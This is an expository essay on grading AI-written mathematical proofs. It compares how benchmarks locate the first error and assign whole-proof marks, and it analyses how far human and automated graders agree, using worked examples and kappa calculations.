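The first is from Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution to a problem on the 2023 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini showed that two expressions were equal for a single input, then treated them as equal in general to match the coefficients of two polynomials. The annotators correctly objected that equality at one point doesn't justify this. For example, x² and 2x − 1 are equal at x = 1 but have different coefficients. The step is wrong under any convention about how much detail a proof needs, because the fact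 Gemini established is too weak to support the conclusion.

The second, from the 2024 shortlist, is harder to classify. Claude Sonnet 4 was trying to rule out every number α that is not an even integer. It wrote α as an odd integer plus a remainder between 2/3 and 1, and applied Weyl's equidistribution theorem, by which the fractional parts of the multiples of an irrational number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The annotators found a mathematical gap, since the argument ignored other possibilities, such as an even integer plus a remainder below 1/3. They also wanted the solver to state which estimate it took from the theorem and how it chose a whole number n. A specialist might be happy to supply those details, in which case this second objection is about how much a solver should write. A grader who waived it would still have to reject the step because of the gap.

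### Missing cases

An omitted case is hard to locate because the error is something missing from the proof. The following proof that n² ≥ n for every integer n omits a case.

1. Consider positive and negative n separately.
2. If n is positive, then n ≥ 1, and multiplying both sides by n gives n² ≥ n.
3. If n is negative, then n² > 0 > n.
4. So n² ≥ n for every integer n.

The solver forgot 0, so one grader may blame step 1, where the list of cases is incomplete, while another may blame step 4, whose conclusion includes 0. Under Pandit and colleagues' rule for missing cases, the error starts at step 4, the last step. Wang and colleagues' software checks a proof piece by piece. It tests whether the cases cover everything where the proof divides into cases, so it would naturally catch the problem at step 1.

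A grader who marks the first false statement may find no error in this proof, because the inequality holds for 0 and so every line is true. If step 1 instead read "Every integer is positive or negative", it would be false and would become the first error, although the proof would omit the same case. The policy in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* is also hard to apply here. Under it, graders flag omitted cases but pass over anything a competent reader could fill in mechanically, and checking that 0² ≥ 0 takes no effort.

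Pandit and colleagues show graders how to mark a missing case, using a proof about all real numbers that treats positive and negative numbers separately but proves the positive case only for integers. They tell graders to mark the step that concludes the positive case. The example proof also omits 0, which they don't mention.

### Claims that the solver takes back

Before settling their rules, Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot in which six annotators labelled the same 18 solutions. In discussion, the annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where a solver tries an approach and abandons it. The team decided that a false claim made while exploring is an error, but exploring itself is not. If a solver tries conservation of energy and then drops it, the attempt counts as an error only if they applied it incorrectly.

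In the divisibility problem, the distinction can depend on small differences in wording. A solver might write, "Can we show that 4 divides n? No, because n could be 6. Use 2 instead." This contains no false claim. Another might write, "4 divides n², so 4 divides n. But that fails for n = 6. Use 2 instead." This solver makes a false claim and corrects it in the next sentence. A solver who writes "so perhaps 4 divides n" falls between the two. Wang and colleagues' annotators would presumably accept all three if the rest of the proof was sound, since any error has been corrected by the end.

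This choice affects how many errors researchers count. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 physics solutions that had a correct answer but also a reasoning error. In eight of them, the model repaired the error or made it in an exploratory branch. In one of these eight, the model wrongly gave a quantity called the Choi rank as 1, then calculated its correct value, d, several steps later. Another seven solutions contained false claims that the answer didn't need, and seven more had slips in algebra or arithmetic that didn't change the answer. Only two had errors that undermined the argument for the answer. A team that counted only unrepaired errors in the main argument would have reported far fewer than 24.

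### Misreadings

A solver who misreads the problem may still reason correctly from the misreading. In an example that Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators, the problem says that a body falls from height R, but in step 2 the solver writes 2R and uses it consistently from then on. In step 7 the solver makes an unrelated mistake about a displacement, and this mistake determines the numerical answer. The first error is in step 2, where the solution misstates the problem, but a grader who wanted to explain the wrong answer would choose step 7.

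Graders can also disagree when a model doesn't write down its misreading of the problem. In one of Uesato and colleagues' examples, a bird flies 300 miles south, 36 miles north and 110 miles south, and the question is how far apart its two homes are. The model adds the three distances, states that the bird travels 446 miles to get from one home to the other, and gives 446 as its answer. The homes are 374 miles apart. Every line before the final answer is true, because the bird does travel 446 miles. A solver could also leave the addition in place and still reach the right answer by calculating 300 − 36 + 110. Under both Yeadon and colleagues' rule and Uesato and colleagues', the error therefore seems to start at the last line, where the model gives the total as the answer. Many graders would prefer to mark the addition, because it is the first sign that the model was calculating the wrong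 quantity. But they have to guess what the addition was for, and other graders may guess differently.

### Definitions that fail later

Suppose a proof begins "Let a, b and c be natural numbers with ab = ac" and continues "so b = c". Some mathematicians count 0 as a natural number and others don't. The proof is fine unless a can be 0, in which case the second line is false, because 0 × 1 = 0 × 2. The opening line isn't false under either definition, but a grader could reasonably mark the error there because the solver didn't specify which one they meant.

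The philosopher Imre Lakatos wrote a book, *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), about a harder example. The book is a dialogue in which a teacher and his pupils discuss Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof by Cauchy, who removes one face, stretches the rest of the surface flat, and draws diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle. He then takes the triangles away one at a time, keeping track of V − E + F.

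A pupil objects with a cube that has a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces is 4 instead of 2. One reply in the dialogue is that this solid isn't a polyhedron. If so, the definition needs tightening and the proof contains no error. The teacher instead looks for the "guilty lemma", the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks. Here the stretching step fails, because removing an outer face leaves the inner surface closed, and a closed surface can't be stretched flat. He then adds the lemma to the theorem as a condition, so the theorem covers only solids whose surface can be stretched flat after a face is removed.

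A different counterexample leads a grader to a different lemma. If a small cube sits in the middle of one face of a larger cube, the total is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. This surface does stretch flat once a face is removed. But the rest of the larger cube's face is a ring, and a single line from its inner edge to its outer edge doesn't divide it in two, so the count goes wrong when the solver draws diagonals. A grader who had thought only of this solid would mark the diagonals as the first error, and one who had thought of the hollow cube would mark the stretching, which comes earlier. Showing the hollow cube to the grader who marked the diagonals might settle the disagreement, unless that grader replied that a hollow cube is not a polyhedron.

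*Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* cites Lakatos to support the view that people decide whether a refutation succeeds by arguing about it, not just by inspecting the proof. So a grader who finds a counterexample may still not know which step is faulty.

### Steps of uneven size

Long steps can hide disagreement between graders about where an error starts. Zheng and colleagues print a model's solution to the problem of finding a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°. In its third step, it correctly says that the cosine is symmetric about 180°, then states the false formula cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and concludes that cos 208° = cos(−28°). From this it gets n = 28, when the answer is 152. The solution's label marks the third step as the first wrong one. One grader might think that the model misunderstood the symmetry and another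 that it forgot a minus sign, since cos θ = −cos(180° − θ) is correct, but both would mark the third step. If the model had spread these lines over three steps, the graders might have marked different ones.

A solver can also spread one mistake over two steps. Suppose step 4 of the divisibility proof were "We claim that 4 divides n" and step 5 were "Indeed, 4 divides n², so 4 divides n." Step 4 would contain the first false statement, but the first bad inference would not appear until step 5. Yeadon and colleagues found that two adjacent steps were often both defensible as the first error, and splitting a claim from its justification is one way this can happen.

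When Wang and colleagues' software splits a long step, it checks the pieces in a fixed order. If a step introduces a new fact and also uses it to change the goal, the software checks the fact first, so that it isn't used as a premise before it has been verified. But graders can also disagree about the splitting, and the two experts who checked the 50 split proofs initially differed on three of them.

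### Would a sharper rule help?

If graders knew to mark an omitted case as an error at the last step, those who noticed the omission would have little left to disagree about. The choice of step is arbitrary, but it works if all graders follow it. Yeadon and colleagues' example about 2R and R similarly reduces disagreement over misreadings that the solver writes down.

*AdvancedMathBench* asks annotators to mark the first *fatal* error and, separately, any *recoverable* errors before it. This improves on recording a single step number, because graders no longer have to choose between the earliest error and the earliest one that matters. But they can still disagree about which errors are fatal. A fatal error invalidates the global chain of reasoning or prevents the proof from establishing its conclusion. A recoverable error needs only a minor correction that leaves the main strategy unchanged.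 Step 4 of the divisibility proof fits both definitions. As written, it prevents the proof from reaching its conclusion, but it can be corrected by changing a few numbers, and the strategy of splitting the divisor into coprime factors still works. Two annotators could therefore agree on what is wrong with the step and how to fix it, but classify the error differently.

A strict enough rule can leave almost nothing to dispute. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests automated graders on mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error. Under its strict matching rule, the grader must name the same numbered result that the author corrected. The rule sensibly excludes other theorems that merely inherit the flaw. But it also excludes unnumbered claims or cases inside the proof of the right theorem, so a grader that identified the exact faulty sentence could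 fail for being too precise. The author's correction can also be in a different place from the error. Lakatos's teacher, for example, found a bad step in the middle of a proof and fixed it by adding a condition to the theorem stated at the top.

A rule can't correct a grader who has misunderstood the proof. Yeadon and colleagues' definition is among the clearest available, yet the physicists and the AI debate using it chose the same step only about half the time when both found an error. Some of these disagreements probably arose because either of two adjacent steps could reasonably be marked, and others because one side missed an earlier mistake. The step numbers alone don't show how many disagreements had each cause.

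### Disputes about mathematics and disputes about convention

When two graders place the first error at different steps, a good way to find out what they disagree about is to ask them whether each statement is true, whether it follows from the ones before it, and what it would take to repair the proof. If their answers match, the remaining dispute is about convention, and the team running the project can settle it by picking a rule. Otherwise, they disagree about the mathematics, and a better definition of "first error" won't resolve that. For example, a grader who believes that 4 divides n whenever 4 divides n² needs to see a counterexample, such as n = 6.

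Gaps are hard to classify this way because they raise both kinds of question. Whether a gap can be filled is a mathematical question, but whether the writer should have filled it depends on the intended reader. It helps to check first whether the gap can be filled, since one that nobody can fill is a problem under any convention that expects a complete proof.

The distinction also affects how to interpret an automated grader's score. Suppose a grader marks step 1 of the divisibility proof because the goal is impossible, but the answer key gives step 4. The grader has identified an important problem with the argument, yet it gets no more credit for the location than a grader that picked step 1 at random.

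Expert mathematicians can disagree about the mathematics itself even after years of studying a proof. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* discusses Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix concluded in 2018 that there was no proof, and Scholze traced the problem to the proof of Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki replied at length but did not convince them or much of the international mathematical community. A more precise rule for locating the first error would not have brought the two sides closer to agreement, because Mochizuki denied that the argument failed where his critics said it did.

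## How whole-proof marks are given

A grader who marks a whole proof must decide how many points to deduct for an error, but not where the error begins. Two graders may both give the divisibility proof 5 out of 7, even though one places the error at step 1 and the other at step 4. Two others may agree on step 4 but give the proof 5 and 1.

### The olympiad scale

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth 7 points each. The organisers prepare a marking scheme for every problem. The leaders of each national team read their own students' answers, then meet coordinators, mathematicians appointed by the host country, to agree on a mark. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to senior coordinators and, if still unresolved, to the jury of team leaders. One group of coordinators handles a given problem for all the countries, which helps them deduct the same number of points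 for the same gap.

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain in the Google DeepMind paper *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that most olympiad solutions marked on this scale get either 5 to 7 points, for being essentially correct, or 0 to 2, because the problem remains unsolved. A marking scheme usually covers the one or two most common approaches, and few solutions fall completely outside it. Luong and colleagues also argue that a scale has an advantage over a yes-or-no verdict because whether a solver has justified a claim in enough detail is partly subjective. On a longer scale, such a doubt may move the mark by a point instead of turning a pass into a fail.

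Partial credit can still decide a medal. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that an AI system took part officially in IMO 2026 and scored 30, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Without those two points, it would have missed gold. The system also produced a later proof for Problem 6, and a panel of independent mathematicians gave it 4 out of 7. They didn't have the official marking scheme, so it is hard to know what the official graders would have given it.

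### What a marking scheme contains

The simplest kind of scheme is a list of results with points attached. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, print one for the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The problem fixes two positive whole numbers k and d, and asks for a proof that when n is odd and large enough, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d. The scheme gives

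- 1 point for a formula for each digit
- 3 points for rearranging the formula so that it is easy to bound
- 2 points for the bound
- 1 point for choosing how large n must be, which the solver loses without a proof that nᵏ has at most k digits

The second item is worth almost half the marks because it contains the main idea. A solver who covers it in one line gets the same 3 points as one who takes a page.

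Ma and colleagues add caps and deductions to their scheme for the next problem in that contest, which is about polynomials. Besides the 5-point cap for a flawed lemma, they cap a solution at 6 points if it doesn't justify the reduction to a simpler case and at 3 if it stops after the counting argument. They deduct 1 point for a minor gap and give no points for merely stating theorems or working through specific examples.

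Even a scheme this detailed leaves room for judgement. It gives 1 of the lemma's 2 points for a partial proof. If a solver gets everything else right but proves the lemma badly, a marker who calls the proof partial will add up the points and give 6, while one who calls it flawed will apply the cap and give 5.

Schemes also differ in whether they deduct points more than once for the same mistake. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions, choosing errors that matched deductions in the scheme. They penalized errors in the fundamental parts of a proof more heavily, since a gap there typically loses points under later headings too. A marker who did the same on the divisibility proof would deduct the 2 points for the factor 2 and also the point for combining the factors.

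The people who set a problem often don't write the scheme used to mark AI proofs of it. The USAMO does not publish official solutions or schemes, so Petrov and colleagues wrote their own schemes from solutions on the Art of Problem Solving forums, after checking those solutions. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a scheme for each problem from the reference solutions, and their experts judged about 85% of the final schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. Both teams let markers depart from the scheme when a solver took a different valid route, so a poor scheme didn't necessarily lead to an inaccurate mark.

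A scheme also reflects what its writer thinks the solver may assume. In *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 Pro drafted two schemes for each university-level problem, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and human experts revised them. The course scheme imitates undergraduate marking, with attention to textbook definitions and explicit derivations. The expert scheme permits steps that a specialist would find trivial. On one problem about graphs, both schemes penalise applying a hypothesis about sets of exactly n/2 points to a larger set. Only the course scheme also deducts marks for assuming that a constant α is below 1/2 without deriving this from the hypothesis.

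The same difference could affect the mark for a correct proof of the divisibility theorem. Suppose a solver argues from unique factorisation that every prime appears an even number of times in n². Since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 divides n², both 2 and 3 appear in n², so each appears at least twice in n² and at least once in n. Hence 6 divides n. An expert would give this full marks, but a lecturer whose class had not yet proved unique factorisation might not.

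In the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, human markers used only the expert scheme, while automated graders used both the expert scheme and the course scheme. When an automated grader using the course scheme disagrees with the human mark, some of the disagreement may come from the difference in schemes.

### Who marks AI proofs

*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) presents a smaller collection with both marks and notes on the errors. The table compares it with the other main collections of human marks.

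| Team | Proofs marked | Scale | Markers | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues | 264, on USAMO 2025 | 0 to 7 | Four former olympiad contestants or finalists in team selection, two per problem | A scheme for each problem, written by the team |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 5,062, mostly on school olympiads | Correct or incorrect | 13 judges with similar backgrounds, one or two per proof | General rules, plus the official solution where available |
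| Ma and colleagues | 435, on 145 problems from six competitions | 0 to 7 | Five experts with olympiad or Putnam experience | A scheme for each problem, drafted by a model |
| Luong and colleagues | 1,000, on olympiad-style problems | 0 to 7, later grouped into four classes | Human experts | Four general ratings and guidelines for each problem |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | Solutions by five models to 272 university-level problems | Six levels from 0 to 1 | 48 people with doctoral-level training | An expert scheme for each problem |
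| Mahdavi and colleagues | 90, on IMO shortlist problems | 1 to 4 | The team's evaluators | A definition of each level |

Most of the markers are former olympiad competitors, who know what counts as progress on a problem and which theorems a solver may quote. University mathematics spans more fields, so Gonzalez and colleagues assigned each university-level problem to someone who had published in its area. The marking took more than 1,000 hours.

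Knowing who wrote a proof might influence the marker. Petrov and colleagues removed the models' names and converted the solutions to PDF, but five models were added after the first round of marking and weren't fully anonymous. This work began the proof marking at MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the marking has since expanded, partly by sending AI proofs to official juries. The jury of the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer contest for university students marked a set of solutions without being told that a model had written them. The jury of the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, marked six sets and knew that they came from models.

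Official juries have their own standards and experience, but they accept few submissions. MathArena's own experts wrote the schemes and marked the solutions for IMC 2025, a contest for university students. For USAMO 2026, a panel of models marked the solutions first, and then people reviewed every one. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that these contests have too few problems to rank models reliably, even when people mark them carefully.

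Dekoninck and colleagues needed thousands of judgements in four weeks, so after the first few hundred proofs they gave judges a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini with a list of possible problems but no verdict. This could have pulled the judges towards the model's opinion, so the team checked whether human verdicts agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts more often after the change. They found no significant difference. That is a sensible test for a general drift towards the model, but it can't show whether judges stopped looking for errors that the summary had missed.

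Some projects record where a proof fails as well as its mark. Petrov and colleagues' markers noted the first incorrect or inadequately explained step, and classed it as a fault of logic, assumption, creativity or calculation. A fault of creativity means the whole strategy is wrong. For example, most models argued that the wrong player wins a certain game. Such a solution has a first failure, but knowing where it occurs gives little idea of what a better solution would look like.

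Mahdavi and colleagues' evaluators labelled each error where it occurred in the text, using categories such as circular reasoning, an invented fact or a proof by example. They could attach several labels when distinct errors occurred together, and added a short comment on any problems. Their data can therefore show when two proofs with the same mark have very different faults.

### Scales with fewer levels

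Judges need a rule for proofs that are nearly right. Dekoninck and colleagues told theirs to call a proof correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. Their examples of 1-point faults are a small, easily fixed computational mistake, a missed edge case that is easy to settle, and a skipped step that follows without much reasoning. The previous section's proof that n² ≥ n for every integer would therefore pass, even though it omits the case n = 0. A proof with two such faults would score 5 and still pass, but one with three would fail.

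Other faults make a proof incorrect outright: leaving out heavy algebra, extending a pattern without proving it, or calling a step trivial when the reason isn't immediately obvious. When a model skips a step as trivial in this way, judges are to assume it doesn't know how to derive that step. A solver may cite a theorem if it has a Wikipedia article and a judge can find it straight away.

A proof marked "correct" in this corpus can still contain an error, even when every grader would locate the first error at the same step. A strict step-by-step grader would reject such a proof, so a team that combines these verdicts with step labels would have to decide how to handle it.

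Luong and colleagues start from four ratings. A correct proof gets 7, an almost correct one with minor errors gets 6, a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results gets 1, and the rest get 0. Their experts could still give any whole number from 0 to 7. To test automated graders on IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 marked proofs, the team groups the experts' marks into four bands of 7, 4 to 6, 1 to 3, and 0. For a second measure, the team converts the automated grader's four labels to 7, 6, 1 and 0 points.

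This conversion loses some information. A proof that a human marked 4 out of 7 counts as almost correct, so a grader that labels it correctly is treated as having given it 6. Luong and colleagues calculate that even a perfect grader would have an average error of 3.9% on this measure. The same proof would count as incorrect under Dekoninck and colleagues' rule. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) uses these 1,000 marks to test cheap graders on the simpler task of passing or failing each proof.

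Mahdavi and colleagues chose four levels because they expected human markers to be less consistent on the 0 to 7 olympiad scale, and because finer marking takes much more effort. The lowest level, which they equate with an olympiad mark of 0 or 1, is for solutions with nothing useful beyond straightforward facts. The second, equivalent to 2 or 3, is for solutions with a few non-trivial facts but no coherent proof. The third, equivalent to 4 or 5, is for proofs that omit one non-trivial part. The highest is for solutions that prove everything required.

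Gonzalez and colleagues' six levels are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A proof with sound logic but a missing edge case or a thin explanation gets 0.9, while one with a small miscalculation or false assumption that the solver quickly corrects gets 0.75. Several small mistakes, or one that affects later steps, give 0.5. A proof gets 0.25 if an error at the start leads to more errors or the solver shows little understanding, and 0 if it is completely wrong, proves something else or relies on invented facts.

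Position plays a part in that scale, since the description of 0.25 mentions an error "at the start", but the error must also lead to further errors. A proof with a mistake in its first line could still earn 0.75 if the solver corrects it in the second.

### How closely human markers agree

Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges assess about a tenth of their proofs. The judges gave the same verdict on 90.4% of these. The team estimates from this how often one judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability p and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

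0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p of about 5%, assuming the judges err independently. But both judges are likely to miss a subtle error and agree on the wrong verdict, so the true error rate could well be higher.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Judges called 43% of the proofs in the corpus correct. If both judges called doubly marked proofs correct at that rate, random verdicts would match 51% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.80. That is good agreement for difficult material. Most of the remaining disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and clearer instructions couldn't resolve those.

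Ma and colleagues gave 41% of the solutions in ProofBench, the dataset of 435 proofs, to more than one expert. The experts' marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, and the experts resolved disagreements by discussion. On the project's website, Ma and colleagues report "over 90% agreement" but don't define agreement, so the 87.5% is the better number to use. It counts a 6 and a 7 as agreement, and also a 4 and a 5, although a 4 and a 5 would lead to opposite verdicts under Dekoninck and colleagues' rule.

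The rate of agreement within one point also needs to be compared with the rate from always giving the same mark, because many proofs get similar marks. Mahdavi and colleagues took 385 solutions from MathArena and removed most of those marked zero, which was a very common mark. On the rest, a grader who always gave the most frequent mark would have come within one point of the human mark 56% of the time. Two people who agree within one point on 87.5% of proofs do much better than that, but by less than the 87.5% alone suggests.

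In a study by Ospanov and colleagues, two experts independently marked 48 flawed solutions to USAMO 2025 problems on the 0 to 7 scale. Their marks were identical for 58% of the solutions, within one point for 85% and within two for 94%, and differed by 0.62 points on average. The researchers had designed the errors to match deductions in the marking scheme, so these solutions were probably easier to mark consistently than a model's spontaneous attempts, whose errors may not match any line of the scheme.

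They also report a *quadratic weighted kappa* of 0.76. This is a version of chance-corrected agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones. Take the average squared difference between the two graders' marks, D, and the average squared difference that would result from pairing their marks at random, Dₑ. Then

κ_w = 1 − D / Dₑ

A difference of 7 points counts 49 times as much as a difference of 1.

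Suppose one grader gives five proofs 7, 6, 0, 1 and 5, and another gives them 7, 7, 0, 0 and 3. The squared differences are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so their mean, D, is 1.2. Pairing every mark from the first grader with every mark from the second gives a Dₑ of 17.76. The weighted kappa is therefore 0.93. It is high, even though the graders gave identical marks to only two of the five proofs, because they agree about which proofs are good and which are bad.

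Mahdavi and colleagues point out that weighted kappa, like plain kappa, can be low despite high raw agreement when one mark dominates. This makes it risky to compare values from datasets with very different distributions of marks.

In a second exercise, Ospanov and colleagues had two experts mark a sample of 50 solutions in which a model had planted errors. The experts gave the same mark to 51% of them and never differed by more than a point. Exact agreement was lower than on the first set, but the second set of marks would probably be more useful to a researcher who needed to know roughly how good each proof was.

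These results help reconcile two opinions about fine scales. Mahdavi and colleagues expect more inconsistency on a 0 to 7 scale, and eight possible marks do allow more ways to differ. Luong and colleagues think a finer scale makes subjective judgements less important, and most of the measured differences are small. A borderline gap may cause more disagreements on the finer scale, but each one matters less. It also helps with verdicts that marks cluster near the ends of the scale, because if few proofs get 4 or 5, few are close to Dekoninck and colleagues' pass mark.

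Partial credit remains the hard part. Mahdavi and colleagues argue that confirming that a complete proof works is simpler than assessing the progress in an incomplete one. A marker who knows one way to solve the problem may still be unable to tell whether an unfinished attempt by a different method was about to succeed. Markers can't settle this with a scheme based on the common solutions, so one may give 2 and another 4, each with a defensible guess about how much work remained.

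### Position and severity

Could one calculate a mark from the location of the first error? An obvious method is to award points for the share of steps that come before it. For a proof with n steps and its first error at step ℓ,

m = 7(ℓ − 1) / n

The divisibility proof has six steps. If a grader marks step 4 as the first error, the proof gets 7 × 3/6 = 3.5. If another grader marks step 1 instead, because it sets an impossible goal, the proof gets 0. The two graders may still agree about every statement in the proof.

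The formula also changes the mark for differences that don't matter. The claims about 3 and 4 could come in either order, but putting the false claim about 4 first would move the error to step 3 and reduce the mark to about 2.3. Adding two true but useless lines at the beginning, such as "n² = n × n", would make it an eight-step proof with the error at step 6 and raise the mark to about 4.4.

Removing steps 1 and 6 leaves an attempted proof of a false statement, but the formula still gives it 3.5 because its first error is in the third of four lines. No marker should give this attempt the same credit as a repairable proof of a true theorem.

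Weighting each step by its importance might improve the formula, but someone would then have to decide which steps contain the main ideas and how much each is worth, which amounts to writing a marking scheme.

Human marks on real AI proofs show the same problem. Luong and colleagues print two solutions with serious faults near the beginning, one marked 6 and the other 0. In the first, a solution to a geometry problem, the model introduces a "key lemma" that is false as written because it omits the condition that a certain line segment has a fixed slope. With that condition, the lemma follows immediately from a standard fact about scaling. The rest of the solution is complete, so the human marker deducted only one point, whereas a grader looking for the first false claim would have flagged the lemma.

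The solution that got 0 was an attempt to prove that x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt for positive numbers x, y, z and t that satisfy 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. The model correctly uses the fact that x + y + z + t is at least four times the fourth root of xyzt. It then replaces the sum in the given condition with this smaller quantity, which is invalid because the condition can hold for the sum and fail for something smaller. This would mean that xyzt can't exceed 16, but 20, 1, 1 and 1 satisfy the condition, since 2 × 23 = 46, and their product is 20.

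This proof, too, can be repaired in two lines. When the product is at most 16, the desired inequality follows from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, without the given condition. When the product is more than 16, the sum s of the four numbers is more than 8. The sum of their squares is then at least s²/4, which is more than 2s, and the given condition says that 2s is at least the product.

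The geometry solution got 6 because the missing condition is easy to supply and the surrounding argument already contains the rest of what the proof needs. The inequality proof got 0 because its repair requires a new idea and a new case, the only one in which the given condition is needed. The false step had hidden the whole difficulty of the problem. The length of a repair is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty, and a marker also has to consider whether the solver has shown any sign of being able to make it.

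A late error can lose just as many marks. In another of Luong and colleagues' problems, the task is to find all strictly increasing functions g that take every real value and satisfy g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried functions of the form g(x) = ax + b, found g(x) = 5x, checked that it worked and gave it as the only solution. The answer is right, but the proof doesn't cover functions of any other form. Luong and colleagues say that such a proof would get "little to no points" at the IMO. The proof has four parts and fails in the last, so the formula would give it 7 × 3/4, or 5.25.

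Under the rule Yeadon and colleagues used for physics solutions, this proof might have no error, because its unjustified conclusion is true. A whole-proof marker still gives it almost no marks, because the real problem was to rule out all the other functions, and o3 made no progress on that.

The two methods differ even more on incomplete proofs. Suppose a solver stops after the counting argument in Ma and colleagues' polynomial problem, without claiming to have finished. Every line may be true and well justified, so there is no natural place to mark a first error, yet the solution earns at most 3 out of 7 under the marking scheme. A marker can treat the stopping point as an error by convention, as Pandit and colleagues do with missing cases, but its location then depends on how long the solution is, not on how much of the problem remains.

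The opposite can happen when a solver makes a mistake and corrects it. Luong and colleagues instruct their automated grader to give a complete and correct solution 7 even if the text contains earlier, abandoned attempts with errors. Yeadon and colleagues would label a false claim in one of those attempts as the first error. Both judgements are reasonable, because the mark applies only to the solver's final argument and the search for the first error includes the attempts that led to it.

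None of this determines the mark for the divisibility proof. The marking scheme imagined earlier would give it 5, and a marker who sees the false claim as a slip that takes a few seconds to correct might give it 6. But the theorem is simple, and its purpose is probably to test whether a student knows that the rule for primes fails for 4. A marker who takes that view could reasonably give 1 or 2, since the solver has failed the main test and the rest is routine.

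The published scales leave similar room for judgment. Under Dekoninck and colleagues' rules, the proof is correct if the judge considers writing 4 instead of 2 an easily fixed mistake, and incorrect if the judge thinks the solver believes a false general principle. A marker using Luong and colleagues' four ratings would have to choose between 6, for a sound core with a minor error, and 1 or 0, for an argument whose core has failed. The proof would get 4 or 5 at Mahdavi and colleagues' third level, which is for proofs that lack one non-trivial part. On Gonzalez and colleagues' scale it would probably get 0.5, because the error disturbs a later step. Multiplied by 7, that is 3.5, which matches the formula's mark for an error at step 4 only by coincidence, since moving the false claim to step 3 would change the formula's mark but not the marker's reasons.

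## Which judgement graders agree on more

Careful graders could place the first error in the divisibility proof at step 1, 3 or 4, and could score the proof anywhere from 1 to 6 out of 7, so neither judgement is perfectly repeatable. But when the same graders judge both whether a solution contains an error and where the first one is, they agree more often on whether there is an error. Part of that gap is inevitable, because graders who agree on where the first error is also agree that there is one. The rest is smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

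### The verdict's head start

Suppose two graders look for the first error in the same set of proofs, and a proof counts as incorrect if it contains any error at all. Whenever they give the same location, they also give the same verdict. Let a be the share of proofs that both accept, b the share that both reject, and s the fraction of the jointly rejected proofs in which they mark the same step. Then

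agreement on the verdict = a + b

agreement on the location = a + bs

Since s can't exceed 1, agreement on the location can't exceed agreement on the verdict. In the earlier example of five proofs, the graders agreed on the location for three and the verdict for four. Likewise, two graders who give a proof the same mark must agree on whether it passes, but two who both pass it may give it different marks, such as 5 and 7 out of 7. A higher raw percentage for the verdict therefore isn't evidence that graders are better at giving verdicts.

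But the inequality is guaranteed only if the verdict is strict. Two judges using Dekoninck and colleagues' pass mark of 5 out of 7 could both mark step 4 of the divisibility proof as the first wrong step, yet one could pass the proof and the other fail it. Across such proofs, they could agree on the location more often than on the verdict.

Correcting for chance removes the advantage that whole-proof verdicts have in raw agreement, and can even make agreement higher for the first wrong step. Suppose two graders each reject 90 out of 100 ten-step proofs. They both reject 81, both accept 1 and split on the other 18. They agree on 82 verdicts, exactly as many as chance would produce, so kappa is 0. If they also mark the same step in all 81 jointly rejected proofs, they agree on 82 locations, counting the proof they both accept. Chance would produce about 9, so kappa is 0.80. The graders agree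 on which proofs are bad no more often than chance would predict, but they agree consistently on where the proofs they both reject go wrong.

### Graders who answered both questions

Yeadon and colleagues had annotators judge physics derivations both ways. The six annotators in their pilot learned from nine worked examples and a training video. Pairs of annotators working independently agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 85.9% on whether the solution contained an error, and 43.4% on the exact step where the error occurred. Agreement on the step rose to 64.3% when choices one step apart counted as a match.

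In the pilot, the team also asked annotators to judge each solution's coherence, but later dropped the question. Annotators gave the same answer in 92.2% of these judgements. They would agree most of the time on such a question, but their answers would provide almost no information about the solutions.

The main study compares physicists with a debate among AI models, not one person with another. In 79.3% of the solutions both labelled, they agreed on whether there was an error. When both named a step, they picked the same one 51.4% of the time, which gives the kappa of about 0.43 calculated earlier.

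The verdict needs the same correction. The final labels put an error in 107 of the 237 solutions, or 45%. If both sides found errors at about that rate, chance alone would make them agree on 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505 of the solutions, so

κ = (0.793 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.58

Both kappas are rough estimates from the published percentages. The verdict's kappa depends on how often each side found an error, but it would fall to 0.43 only if both had found one in fewer than about a quarter of the solutions. Agreement is therefore probably still higher on the verdict, but the gap is 28 percentage points in raw agreement and only about 0.15 in kappa.

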